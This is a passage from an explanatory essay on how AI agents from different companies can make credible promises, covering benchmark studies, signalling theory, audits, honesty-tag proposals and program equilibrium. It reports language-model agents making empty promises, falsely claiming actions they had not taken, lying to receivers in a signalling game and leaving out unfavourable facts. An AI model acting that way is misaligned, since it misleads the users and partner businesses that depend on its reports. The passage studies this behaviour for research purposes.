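| Basic tools and a way to contact human staff | 23.7% |

When the models had no tools, 37.2% of their responses contained an empty promise and another 8.7% falsely claimed that the model had done something. The failure rate ranged from about 35% for Qwen3.5 9B to 60% for Ministral 3 14B. In 41.2% of responses, the models correctly declined or told users how to get what they wanted on their own, so they often recognised their limits.

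GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, failed only 4.4% of the time without tools and never made a false claim in 5,860 responses. When it had a scheduler, it often asked a question before acting, and it failed to make the necessary call for only about 1% of its promises.

The 45.9% is probably somewhat too high. The program that labelled the responses tended to count polite refusals as empty promises, and Tang and colleagues calculate that the true rate is at least 31.5%. The rate also depends on the requests. Without tools, the models failed on 51.7% of the requests that the researchers wrote from templates but on 26.2% of those adapted from voice-assistant commands. These two figures also cover a customer-service role. The comparison with GPT-6.1 Sol is less exact, because that model also judged the responses, including its own, and ran with different settings, but these factors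 are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

Tang and colleagues tried three remedies: telling the models what they could do between messages, firmly instructing them never to promise an action without scheduling it, and having a checker flag bad replies for the models to rewrite. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
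|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about what the model can do | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Firm instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Checking and rewriting | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Checking worked best overall, but it led the models to refuse honestly instead of making bad promises, and did not get them to use the scheduler. A customer who wanted a reminder would at least know not to wait for one.

The tractor maker could run such a check on its own agent before a message goes out, but the pump maker can't, because it doesn't know which tools that agent has. A shared language could help by requiring a promise to include evidence of the action behind it. For example, a promise to ship on Tuesday could include the haulier's booking number, which the pump maker could confirm with the haulier. This would rule out many empty promises, but a dishonest company could make a booking and cancel it an hour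 later.

### Whether contracts work better in code or in English

A game called CT-Bench tests more directly whether the form of an agreement matters. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had pairs of language models cross a four-by-four board of mostly red and blue squares. To enter a square, a player must give up a chip of the same colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the neutral green squares. Players get 20 points for reaching the far corner, plus 5 for every chip left over, but nothing if they don't reach it.

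On 20 of the boards, each player needed exactly two chips from the other. In the main version of the game, players could not swap chips directly. They could only promise to use their own chips for a partner's later step, and they were free to break that promise. A player that no longer needed its partner to finish its path therefore had a reason to keep its chips.

In some games, players could negotiate a contract before anyone moved. Wyse and colleagues compared two ways of recording an agreement about who would pay for which squares.

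- **In code.** A judge model turned the agreement into a list of squares, with the payer and the colour of the chip for each. Both players had to accept the list. Software then transferred the chips automatically, and a player who could not pay scored zero.
- **In natural language.** Nobody wrote a list. At every turn, the judge reread the whole negotiation and decided whether the agreement covered the proposed move. If it did, the software transferred the chip.

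On the boards where each player needed the other, both players finished 79% of the time with contracts in code, 61% with no contract and 46% with contracts in natural language. Cobben and colleagues had found that a binding contract hardly helped, but their contracts existed only in the prompt. In this experiment, the software carried out the terms, so a player could not promise a chip and then withhold it.

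Misreading by the judge does not seem to explain why natural-language contracts did so badly, since the judge made only three errors among the 1,155 moves it approved. The players also did not agree on less, because both types of contract covered about 2.6 of the four squares the two players needed between them in each game. They had to arrange the rest through ordinary, breakable promises.

The difference arose in these extra arrangements. With contracts in code, players proposed 3.0 of them per game and accepted 1.4. With natural-language contracts, they proposed 1.4 and accepted 0.7. If each arrangement covered one square, the total would be about 4.0 squares with code, which is what the players needed, and 3.3 with natural language. When a model refused a trade, it cited the contract as the justification in its reasoning 94% of the time with natural language and 74% with code. Wyse and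 colleagues conclude that the models relied too heavily on the natural-language contracts and did not notice that they still needed to trade.

This makes sense if a list shows more clearly what an agreement leaves out. But the contracts differed in more than their wording. Players with a contract in code saw a summary of the terms and had to accept it, whereas those with a natural-language contract had only their conversation. A short summary in plain English that both players explicitly approved might have worked as well as code.

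The benefit also varied widely between models. The next table covers all 80 boards, including some where a player could finish without help. The second column shows how often a model failed to pay for a step as promised when there was no contract, and the other columns show how often both players finished.

| Model | Broken promises | No contract | Code | Natural language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 43% | 76% | 55% |
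| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 82% | 86% | 65% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 95% | 94% | 62% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 71% | 69% | 65% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 44% | 80% | 65% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 26% | 68% | 29% |

GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models account for nearly all the gain from contracts in code. The other three models already finished most of their games and hardly changed. Llama 4 Scout broke about half its promises but did no better with a contract it could not break, so broken promises were not the only obstacle. Natural-language contracts helped GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-235B but clearly hurt Llama 4 Maverick.

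The form of a contract also affected who benefited. On 40 boards, one player could finish alone while the other needed help. When contracts about squares were written in code, the weaker player scored 68% more on average than with no contract, while the stronger player's score hardly changed. Wyse and colleagues also tested contracts in which players shared points for finishing instead of giving points for squares. Under these contracts, only one player received points from the other on 39% of the unequal boards.

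All of these games paired a model with a copy of itself. Two copies will probably read an ambiguous sentence the same way, but the manufacturers' agents may not, so self-play may understate the advantage of code for agents from different developers. It also cannot show whether one model would learn to write terms that another misreads. Each model except GPT-4.1 played each board only once per contract type, and all six models are much weaker than the best ones now available.

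A small board also suits contracts in code because the players can foresee every possible move. The sale of the bearings could go wrong in ways nobody listed, such as a flood closing the road. Wyse and colleagues acknowledge that precise contracts may do worse in such conditions. A judge that reads natural language could consider what the parties would have wanted, but both would have to trust its judgement.

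### A language that includes the players' motives

Neither a list of squares nor a record of debts shows why anyone would keep to it. *Pact*, by Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues at the Basis Research Institute in New York (2026), describes a language meant to include those reasons. The paper argues that natural-language agreements between agents are too ambiguous and too hard to enforce, so a negotiation should end in a program that both sides can analyse.

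Pact builds on choreographic programming, in which a single program describes a whole exchange and a compiler derives each participant's part from it. Every step that sends a message has a matching step that receives it, so neither side waits for a message that will never come. But this method assumes that the participants cooperate, so Pact adds three things, which the researchers illustrate with the sale of a book.

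1. **Choices.** The program marks the points at which somebody decides something. The seller chooses a price, and the buyer chooses whether to accept it.
2. **Values.** Each agent declares what it cares about. The buyer, for instance, declares that it values the quality of the book.
3. **Unknown facts.** The program treats the quality of the book as a choice made by "the world", and each agent supplies its own beliefs about how good books usually are.

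With these additions, every Pact program corresponds to a formal game, so an agent can work out before agreeing whether taking part is worthwhile. Gopinathan and colleagues built a tool that does this by having a simulated buyer and seller reason about each other. A naive buyer takes a high price as a sign of a good book, and a seller that foresees this asks a high price for bad books too. A buyer that reasons further ahead treats a high price as weaker evidence of quality.

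The agents do not declare how much they value anything, because Gopinathan and colleagues think no reasonable agent would report this honestly. Each side must therefore guess the other's payoffs, as with cheap talk. The declaration still has some use, since a buyer that does not mention wanting the book may receive proposals in which it pays and gets nothing.

Pact's designers have yet to write a full formal definition or prove that the translation into games is correct, and they are still investigating how to compute equilibria. The bookseller example also leaves out the problem that the two manufacturers face. Once the buyer accepts the price, the program exchanges the book for the money, and neither side has a choice at that point. Pact adds its choices and values to an earlier program, and in the compiled version of that program, the seller sends the book before the buyer pays. Nothing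 prevents a buyer from running different software that stops after the book arrives.

A designer could add a choice between paying and keeping the money. The analysis should then show that a buyer caring only about the book and its bank balance will not pay. The seller would learn of the danger before sending the book, but something outside the program would have to give the buyer a reason to pay.

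## What makes lying expensive

A seller that has already been paid needs some reason to ship, and the threat of a loss can provide one. A promise is easier to believe if making it would not be worthwhile for an agent that plans to break it, or if the agent would lose more than it gained by breaking it.

### A signal that only some senders can afford

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who cannot tell good applicants from poor ones before hiring. In the main example, a poor worker is worth 1 to the employer and a good worker 2. Education does not make anyone more productive, but *y* units of it cost a poor worker *y* in money and effort and a good worker only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units and 1 to everyone else.

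1. Less education than *y*\* brings no extra pay, and neither does more, so each worker chooses either none or exactly *y*\*.
2. A poor worker gets 1 without education and 2 − *y*\* with it, and so goes without if *y*\* is above 1.
3. A good worker gets 2 − *y*\*/2 with education, which is better than 1 if *y*\* is below 2.

Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. At 1.5, a good worker ends up with 1.25, while a poor worker who got the same education would end up with only 0.5. The employer's belief that educated workers are better is then true, although education taught them nothing useful.

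In general, for a signal to be credible, a trustworthy sender must lose less by sending it than it gains from being believed, and an untrustworthy sender must lose more than it gains.

Signalling that separates good workers from poor ones can leave everybody worse off. If a fifth of the workers are poor and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.8. With signalling, good workers end up with at most 1.5 and poor workers with 1.

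### Why cheats are hard to price out

In the sale of the bearings, being believed is worth more to a cheat than to an honest seller, whereas in Spence's example it is worth the same to both groups. Without a deal, the tractor maker gets 1. If the pump maker believes the promise and pays first, an honest tractor maker ships the bearings and gets 2, while a dishonest one keeps them and gets 3. The signal must therefore cost an honest seller less than 1 and a cheat more than 2. A signal that costs both the same cannot work here, because whenever an honest seller would gain from sending it, a cheat would too.

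Suppose the pump maker asks to inspect the 4,000 bearings before paying. This costs an honest seller 0.3 in staff time, leaving it with 1.7. A fraudster with no bearings would have to borrow some for, say, 2.5, which would leave it with 0.5, less than if it had not tried. The inspection proves that a seller can ship, but it does not deter a company that owns the bearings and plans to sell them to somebody else after the pump maker pays, because that company also spends only 0.3.

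### Peacocks

A similar problem arises in biology, where animals would gain by exaggerating their quality. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that a signal such as the peacock's tail is reliable because it is wasteful, an idea known as the "handicap principle". Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, modelled this idea mathematically and proved that such signalling can be stable under fairly general conditions.

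*Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) restates Grafen's example of males that display to females. A male's quality *q* lies between 0.2 and 0.8. A display of size *s* multiplies his payoff by *q*<sup>*s*</sup>, so the same display reduces a weak male's payoff more. Being judged by females to have quality *r* multiplies his payoff by *r*<sup>0.3</sup>.

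If the weakest males do not display, the strongest display at about *s* = 0.59 in equilibrium. The display reduces their payoff by 12%, but being taken for a male of strength 0.8 instead of 0.2 raises it by 52%. A weak male who copied the display would get the same 52% increase, but the display would reduce his payoff by 61%, leaving him with only 58% of what he had before.

### Honest signals can be free

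Lachmann and colleagues showed that honesty does not require this waste. The penalty for a false signal deters liars, and honest senders need never incur it. In their simplest example, an animal can signal any quality up to its true one without harm but dies if it signals more, so every animal signals honestly and none is harmed. They also proved that milder penalties can work, with arbitrarily little waste from honest signals.

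Számadó, Zachar and colleagues found in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (2023) that an honest signal can even benefit its sender, whatever the receiver does. For example, a company that keeps accurate stock records saves money and can also prove more easily what it has in stock.

Lachmann and colleagues give the male house sparrow's black bib as an example of an honest signal that takes almost no resources to produce. The bib indicates how well he fights. Other sparrows can test it by starting a fight, and they attack birds whose bibs exaggerate their strength. But a peahen cannot test a peacock's genes before she mates, and by the time his offspring show their quality, she cannot punish him. The researchers therefore expect signals to take few resources where interests coincide or the receiver can check the claim, and more resources elsewhere.

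A business deal can contain both kinds of claim. The pump maker can check whether there are 4,000 bearings in the warehouse, but it may never find out whether the tractor maker kept a promise not to pass its order data to a competitor.

### Why words cannot carry the cost

Building the cost of lying into a shared language's vocabulary, perhaps by charging an agent every time it uses the word "guarantee", fails because the right charge for a word depends on what it refers to. Lachmann and colleagues illustrate this with a six-word language in which a man asks a relative for food by saying "goat", "rabbit" or "apple" and then "one", "two" or "three". The word "two" must cost enough to stop him asking for two goats when he needs one, but then it costs too much to use for apples. A flat fee for "guarantee" would similarly be too low for 4,000 bearings or too high for four.

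The penalty for lying has to depend on the whole sentence and on whether it is true. This is possible if the listener, or somebody acting for the listener, imposes it. Such a penalty is also likely to last longer than the difficulty of producing a signal, because senders keep looking for easier ways to produce signals but cannot lower a penalty that somebody else sets.

A shared language helps here by reducing misunderstandings, which penalties make more harmful. If sparrows misread bibs, they fight even when every bib is accurate. If the pump maker penalises the tractor maker for bearings that left on Tuesday but arrived on Wednesday, it may be punishing a company that kept the promise it thought it had made.

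### How large a penalty has to be

Once the pump maker has paid, the tractor maker gains 1 by telling a lie that is believed. If the chance of detection is 20%, the tractor maker expects to pay a fifth of the penalty, so the penalty must exceed 5 to deter the lie. That is two and a half times what the tractor maker earns from the completed deal. If the chance of detection is 5%, the penalty must exceed 20.

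*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) uses a similar formula in which a liar who is caught also loses the gain. If the pump maker can stop its payment when it detects the lie, the tractor maker risks losing both the penalty and the gain of 1, so at 20% detection a penalty above 4 is enough to make lying unprofitable.

Large penalties cannot fully make up for poor detection, because they also fall on honest sellers who are wrongly found guilty. Suppose an honest seller gains 1 from each deal before penalties, the penalty is 5, and the seller is wrongly found guilty in one deal out of 20. It loses an average of 0.25 per deal, a quarter of its gain. If the error rate were one in five, the seller would gain nothing from trading honestly.

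### Which costs affect an AI agent

An AI agent usually owns nothing, so its operator pays for whatever the agent spends or forfeits. A penalty can still influence the agent in two ways. To avoid paying, the operator may choose and instruct its agent more carefully, or the agent may take the penalty into account because it has been told or trained to. If neither happens, the penalty may compensate the victim but will not prevent the lie.

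*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) sorts costly signals into four kinds, based on when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on the sender keeping its word. A 2023 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied these four kinds to AI policy.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | CSET's example | In the sale of the bearings |
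|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models | A public promise to deliver |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does | Investment in testing facilities | Computation spent on a useless puzzle |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification of AI systems | A monthly fee for an outside monitor |
| Reducible | Now, but it can recover the cost by keeping its word | Investment in models that are easier to interpret | Prepaid freight |

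**Tied hands.** A public promise binds a company because breaking it could drive customers away. This does little to bind an AI agent if nobody can trace the agent to its operator, or if the operator can replace it under a new name.

**Sunk costs.** An agent that burns $50 of computing time proves that its operator had $50. This is evidence of good intent only if the same display costs bad senders more, which it might if fraudsters have to approach many more buyers for each sale. Suppose each message requires computation costing 0.05. An honest seller that closes one deal for every ten messages spends 0.5 per deal, which is less than the 1 it gains. A fraudster that fools one buyer in a hundred spends 5 to gain 2. Requiring the computation therefore deters mass fraud, but not a fraudster that has picked its victim well.

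**Instalment costs.** The tractor maker could agree to pay an outside monitor every month, but could cancel the contract the day after the pump maker pays. Quek notes that a sender who can stop paying may need to tie its hands as well.

**Reducible costs** seem better suited to agents because they change the incentive to keep a promise. Suppose the tractor maker's cost of shipping the bearings includes 0.4 for freight. If it has already paid the haulier and cannot get a refund, keeping the bearings earns it 2.6 instead of 3, while shipping still earns 2. The gain from cheating falls from 1 to 0.6, and at 20% detection the penalty needed to deter cheating falls from 5 to 3.

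Quek tested how people respond to these costs in an experiment with 1,707 American adults. They read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory. Making the threat had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". All four kinds of cost made the threat more credible at 10, but only reducible costs did at 2. These participants were judging countries, however, and AI agents may respond differently.

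### When AI makes a signal cheap

A signal that relies on effort loses value when AI can supply the effort. A detailed delivery plan used to be some evidence that a supplier took an order seriously, but an agent can now write one in seconds. Job applications have the same problem. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) cites research showing that written applications have become less informative, including *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025).

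In Vaccari's model, AI reduces effort more for less able people than for more able ones, which makes the more able easier to imitate. More able people may then have to produce so much more to stand out that they end up worse off, even though each piece of work takes them less effort.

Spence's example shows how this can happen. Suppose AI lowers the cost of a unit of education from 1 to 0.5 for less productive workers and from 0.5 to 0.4 for more productive ones. Less productive workers will now copy any signal below 2 units, so the threshold has to rise from 1 unit to 2. A more productive worker used to pay at least 0.5 to stand out and now pays at least 0.8.

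Senders can switch to evidence that is harder for AI to produce, such as a supervised work trial in Vaccari's model. The tractor maker could send 50 sample bearings instead of writing a longer proposal.

### What models do when the listener can check some claims

Checking costs money, so a listener usually has to choose which claims to check. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces a game called MixTalk to test how language models handle this. One model plays a sender, such as a job applicant, an insurance claimant or a used-car seller, and the other plays the receiver.

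1. The sender learns 12 or 24 facts about its case, each scored from 0 to 4. It decides which ones to state, possibly falsely, and adds a short persuasive text. Each claim costs it something.
2. The receiver has tools to check half of the facts, though some tools are unreliable. It pays for each check and can make between two and four in the small version, or between three and eight in the large one.
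3. The receiver estimates every fact. It earns more the more accurate it is and the less it spends on checks.
4. The sender gains if the receiver gets some facts right and overestimates others. If a fully reliable check exposes a false claim, the sender gets nothing for persuasion in that game, but still pays for its claims.

Five models played each other in both roles, with 90 games per pairing in each version. The table shows their average payoffs over both versions.

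| Model | As sender | As receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that good senders tend to be poor receivers. This holds for Kimi and Gemini, but GPT-5 mini did well in both roles and GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both.

The penalty did not stop the models from lying, though they seem to have gained little from it. In the small version, Grok misstated checkable facts about five times as much as GPT-5 mini, but both earned 0.51. Kimi lied roughly as much as Grok and earned 0.53. In the large version, receivers exposed Kimi's lies more often, and Grok earned more than Kimi.

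Receivers can also check too much. In the small version, GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate as Gemini (0.83 versus 0.84), but it spent 1.03 on checks to Gemini's 0.33, so it ended with a loss. Mahmud and colleagues later gave Grok advice drawn from the most successful receivers, including a cap on spending. In the large version, this cut its spending on checks by 19% and raised its payoff by 6%.

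They also replayed the games between Grok as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver under two other rules. When the receiver could check nothing, Grok lied and exaggerated much more. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about every fact that Grok mentioned, Grok almost stopped lying but left out unfavourable facts. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under this second rule and least accurate without checks.

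A rule that punishes only false statements encourages silence. A shared protocol for buying parts could counter this by requiring a seller of bearings, for example, to state how many it has, where they are and whether anyone else has a claim on them. The buyer would then notice if the seller left any of this out.

### Whether the threat of an audit keeps agents honest

Bańka and Chudziak tested random audits in a simulated trading firm. GPT-4.1 played both the trader, who proposed trades, and the risk manager, who approved or rejected them. About half of the trades were ambiguous, which meant they were within the firm's limits by no more than 8%.

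In one condition, the trader submitted only the trade. In the other, it also submitted a short explanation and up to four claims in a fixed format, such as the trade's purpose and whether its risk was within the limit. The risk manager audited a set share of proposals and rejected ambiguous trades that came without claims, unless the reported figures were comfortably within the limits. Each setting covered 200 cases, repeated five times.

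With claims, the risk manager approved more than 96% of ambiguous trades, whatever share of proposals it audited. Without claims, it approved about 9% when there were no audits and none when it audited everything. When it audited 30% of proposals, the two agents' combined payoff was 1.61 with claims and 0.13 without. Fewer than 1% of the trades approved with claims broke the limits.

Bańka and Chudziak attribute these results to the risk manager's ability to check the claims. But it approved over 96% of ambiguous trades even when it never audited any. The ambiguous trades were all designed to be within the limits, so approving them was always right. The risk manager rejected the trades without claims because the rules required it. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test explanations in ordinary prose without the fixed claims, which might have worked as well.

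Their own formula also suggests that something other than audits kept the trader honest. They varied the reward for an approved trade and the penalty for a lie while auditing 30% of proposals. The third column of the table shows what a lie would earn on average if every audit exposed it.

| Reward | Penalty | Average gain from lying | Approved trades that broke the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2% |
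| 2 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | −0.5 | 0.0% |

Lying would have been profitable in the first two settings, and very profitable in the second, yet almost no forbidden trades got through. GPT-4.1 apparently did not exploit the weak penalty. This is reassuring about GPT-4.1 in this role, but the pump maker could not count on another company's agent to behave the same way.

The same problem affects the finding about audits that check fewer claims. Checking one random claim per audit let through about as few forbidden trades (0.6%) as checking all four (1.0%). But if the trader seldom lied anyway, this does not show that a single check is enough to deter an agent that would otherwise lie.

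### Words reserved for the truth

A speaker could also set aside certain wording that it never uses falsely. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* proposes this for AI companies that want to make genuine offers to their own models. Companies routinely lie to models in tests and control most of what the models see, so models have good reason to doubt their offers.

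Under the draft, a company would place important statements between two special tags and commit never to deceive a model intentionally with anything between them. There are two exceptions. Training data taken from elsewhere may contain the tags around false statements, and the company may test some models with false tagged statements if it has trained them to expect this. Several rules protect the tags:

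- Only designated administrators may use them, and only rarely.
- The company removes the tags, and strings that closely resemble them, from everything that users and other staff send to the model.
- It trains the model to recognise the real tags.
- It logs every known use, and a compliance officer reviews the log and publishes a report each quarter.

Some of this would carry over to agents from different companies. The tractor maker could publish a list of phrases that its agent uses only when they are true, record each use and let an outsider compare the record with what happened. Using one of these phrases falsely would then harm the company more than an ordinary lie, because it would make all of the agent's later statements with such phrases less believable. The company could also sign a contract to pay for each violation, a variant Forethought mentions.

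But the draft forbids only intentional deception, and the pump maker cannot observe intent. Singh's approach would suit promises between companies better, because under it a missed shipment is a violation whatever the agent intended.

Forgery is also a bigger problem between companies. In Forethought's scheme, one company sends the statement, trains the listener and filters everything the listener reads. The tractor maker does none of this for the pump maker's agent. Anyone who has seen the reserved phrase can copy it, as imitators copied the secret handshake. A fraudster could instead use a phrase that differs by one letter. Even without forgery, the phrase loses its value if sales agents start adding it to every message.

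Forethought suggests that a company could keep its tag secret and publish only a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets a listener recognise the tag without revealing it beforehand. Between companies, this would work only once, because as soon as the tractor maker used its tag, the pump maker would know it and could impersonate the tractor maker to others. A digital signature avoids this problem because the listener can check it without learning how to produce it. The signature would prove who made the promise, but the pump maker would still need a reason to believe the promise.

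### Signals that depend on what the sender is

Some evidence is hard to fake no matter what resources a sender has. Spence distinguishes signals, which a sender can choose, from "indices", such as age, which it cannot alter. Lachmann and colleagues give the example of stripes that make an animal's body size easier to judge. The stripes need not be a burden to grow, but they do not make a small animal look large.

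An agent that solves a difficult problem in ten seconds gives similar evidence of its ability, since a weaker agent could not. But a capable agent may still be dishonest, so the pump maker would learn more from the software that decides whether to ship after payment.

Software is much easier to change than body size, though. The tractor maker could show the pump maker one program and run another, or replace the program as soon as the payment arrives. Its code is an index in Spence's sense only if the pump maker can check that the tractor maker is running the program it showed and cannot replace it before the bearings ship.

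## Programs that read each other before acting

Suppose both manufacturers can make these checks. Each company leaves its decision to a program. One program pays or keeps the money, and the other ships or keeps the bearings. The programs receive each other's code and then run once, and nobody can change them in between. Proving that the code a company shows is the code it runs is a separate problem.

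*Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds on the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player would do better by submitting a different one. In the simplest cooperative example, each company submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and otherwise defects.

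With the payoffs used earlier for the bearings, each company then gets 2. If the tractor maker submits anything else, the pump maker's program defects, and the tractor maker gets at most 1. Neither company can gain by switching programs, so cooperation is an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, without a court, a deposit or a reputation to enforce it.

Unlike the secret handshake, this signal is the whole program, so an imitator that copies it also copies the instruction to cooperate.

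The weakness is that the two files must match exactly. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that the programs defect against each other if one contains an extra comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot because it cooperates only within its own clique. A company could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to choose them all in advance.

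### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

Barasz and colleagues study a more flexible program called FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No program can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

When both companies use FairBot, both programs cooperate. This result is less obvious, since each program seems to be waiting for the other and one might expect both searches to fail. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none of them answered correctly at first.

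The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a proof system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. In the bearings example, let PAY mean that the pump maker's program pays, and let SHIP mean that the tractor maker's program ships.

1. The pump maker's program pays if it finds a proof of SHIP. So if SHIP is provable, PAY is true. In the same way, if PAY is provable, SHIP is true.
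2. Suppose the combined statement "PAY and SHIP" is provable. Then each half is provable, so by step 1 each half is true.
3. Therefore, if "PAY and SHIP" is provable, it is true. This follows from the two programs' code and elementary logic, so the proof system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove "PAY and SHIP" itself.
5. Both programs find a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

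Löb's theorem depends on a sentence that refers to itself. Let Q be the sentence "if Q is provable, then P is true", and assume the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".

1. Suppose Q is provable. The system can then also prove that Q is provable, because it can check the proof. Combining this with Q, it can prove P.
2. So if Q is provable, P is provable, and by the assumption P is then true.
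3. But "if Q is provable, then P is true" is exactly what Q says, so this argument has proved Q.
4. Q is therefore provable, and by step 2, P is true. The system can carry out this whole argument, so it can prove P.

The argument does not work equally well for mutual defection, because FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, and defects otherwise. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also examines the reverse of FairBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though its rule sounds friendlier than FairBot's.

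The reverse program also loses to FairBot. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), which lists ten open problems about programs that read each other, left this match unsolved. Duclaux and colleagues solved it by noticing that the two programs are the same except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped. Swapping the two words throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two searches therefore succeed or fail together, which means one program cooperates and the other defects. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

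Barasz and colleagues' version of FairBot can use proofs of any length, so no computer could run it. Critch limited the length of the proofs and showed that two FairBots still cooperate if the limit is high enough. If it is too low, both defect. Critch also proved that differently written programs cooperate if each accepts any proof of the other's cooperation up to a limit that grows with the length of the other's code, so a difference in comments or programming language no longer matters.

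FairBot is still more a theoretical result than a usable tool. Duclaux and colleagues note that even the limited search is impractical to run, so instead of running the programs, they proved what the programs would do.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would earn more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits programs that always cooperate. Companies that adopted a common standard would have to decide whether to allow such exploitation.

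### Copying a simulated opponent

A program could also run the other program to see what it does. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither program reaches a decision. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) solves this by giving each program a small probability of cooperating without running the other.

1. With a small probability, say 5%, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent.
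2. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it, and does what the simulated opponent does.

If both companies use this program, each simulation has a 5% chance of being the last. The chain contains 20 programs on average and exceeds 100 in about 0.6% of cases. The last program in the chain cooperates, the program simulating it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so both companies' programs always cooperate.

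Unlike FairBot, this program can be exploited slightly. It cooperates 5% of the time even with a program that always defects. With the bearings payoffs, the defector averages 1.1, still well below the 2 it would get by cooperating, and the exploited program averages 0.95 instead of 1.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The program uses a simulation in place of the previous round. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), programs that simulate and programs that look for proofs also cooperate with each other, so companies could use different methods.

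Simulation becomes unmanageable with three companies, because each program has to simulate two others. With a 5% chance of stopping, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the number almost doubles at every level. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) showed that simulating programs can support a much wider range of outcomes if they have a common source of random numbers, which a shared protocol could easily provide.

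### What a language adds to readable code

Code defines what a program will do, so companies that can read each other's code have less need for a language to define their promises. But they still have to agree on what counts as a proof. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different formal systems, provided that both systems can prove everything provable in some common system that is strong enough for Löb's argument. A standard could specify that common system.

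It could also restrict how companies write their programs. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, considers it hopeless in practice to prove how an arbitrary program written by an adversary behaves. In a 2013 tournament that Glass describes, programs received each other's source code, but the top three did not use it and played at random. Programs written in a small language for payment and delivery decisions would be much easier to analyse. The tractor maker could attach a proof that its program will ship, and the pump maker would only have to check the proof, which is usually far easier than finding one.

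Readable code also creates the problem of choosing among many equilibria. According to *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Tennenholtz proved that any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what that player could secure alone. Each manufacturer can secure 1 by defecting, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Two programs that always cooperate with each other, for an average of 2 each, are also an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, the pump maker always pays but the tractor maker ships only three times in four, so the pump maker averages 1.5 and the tractor maker 2.25.

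Suppose the companies use programs that cooperate only with a matching program. If each submits the version that favours itself, the programs do not match, and both companies get 1. They need to agree on a version beforehand.

Cheap talk can help the companies choose the same program, although it could not solve the original prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the tractor maker's agent says, "I will submit standard program 7," which cooperates only with an identical program. The program's code makes this promise credible. If the pump maker believes it, it submits program 7 too, and the tractor maker then gets 2 by keeping its word and 1 by breaking it. A tractor maker that plans to defect gains nothing by lying, because program 7 will defect against it. The pump maker risks nothing by believing the message, since program 7 earns at least as much as always defecting.

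This works well when there is one obvious program to choose. If several versions divide the gains differently, the companies have to bargain. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that programs like FairBot give no guidance on how to settle such conflicts. A shared language could specify a default, but the companies would first have to accept it.

### How much of the program has to be visible

A company may not want to show its whole program. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that receive only partial information about each other. They proved that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, the possible outcomes are the same as in the original game, at least when players do not randomise their choice of program. In the bearings example, that outcome is mutual defection.

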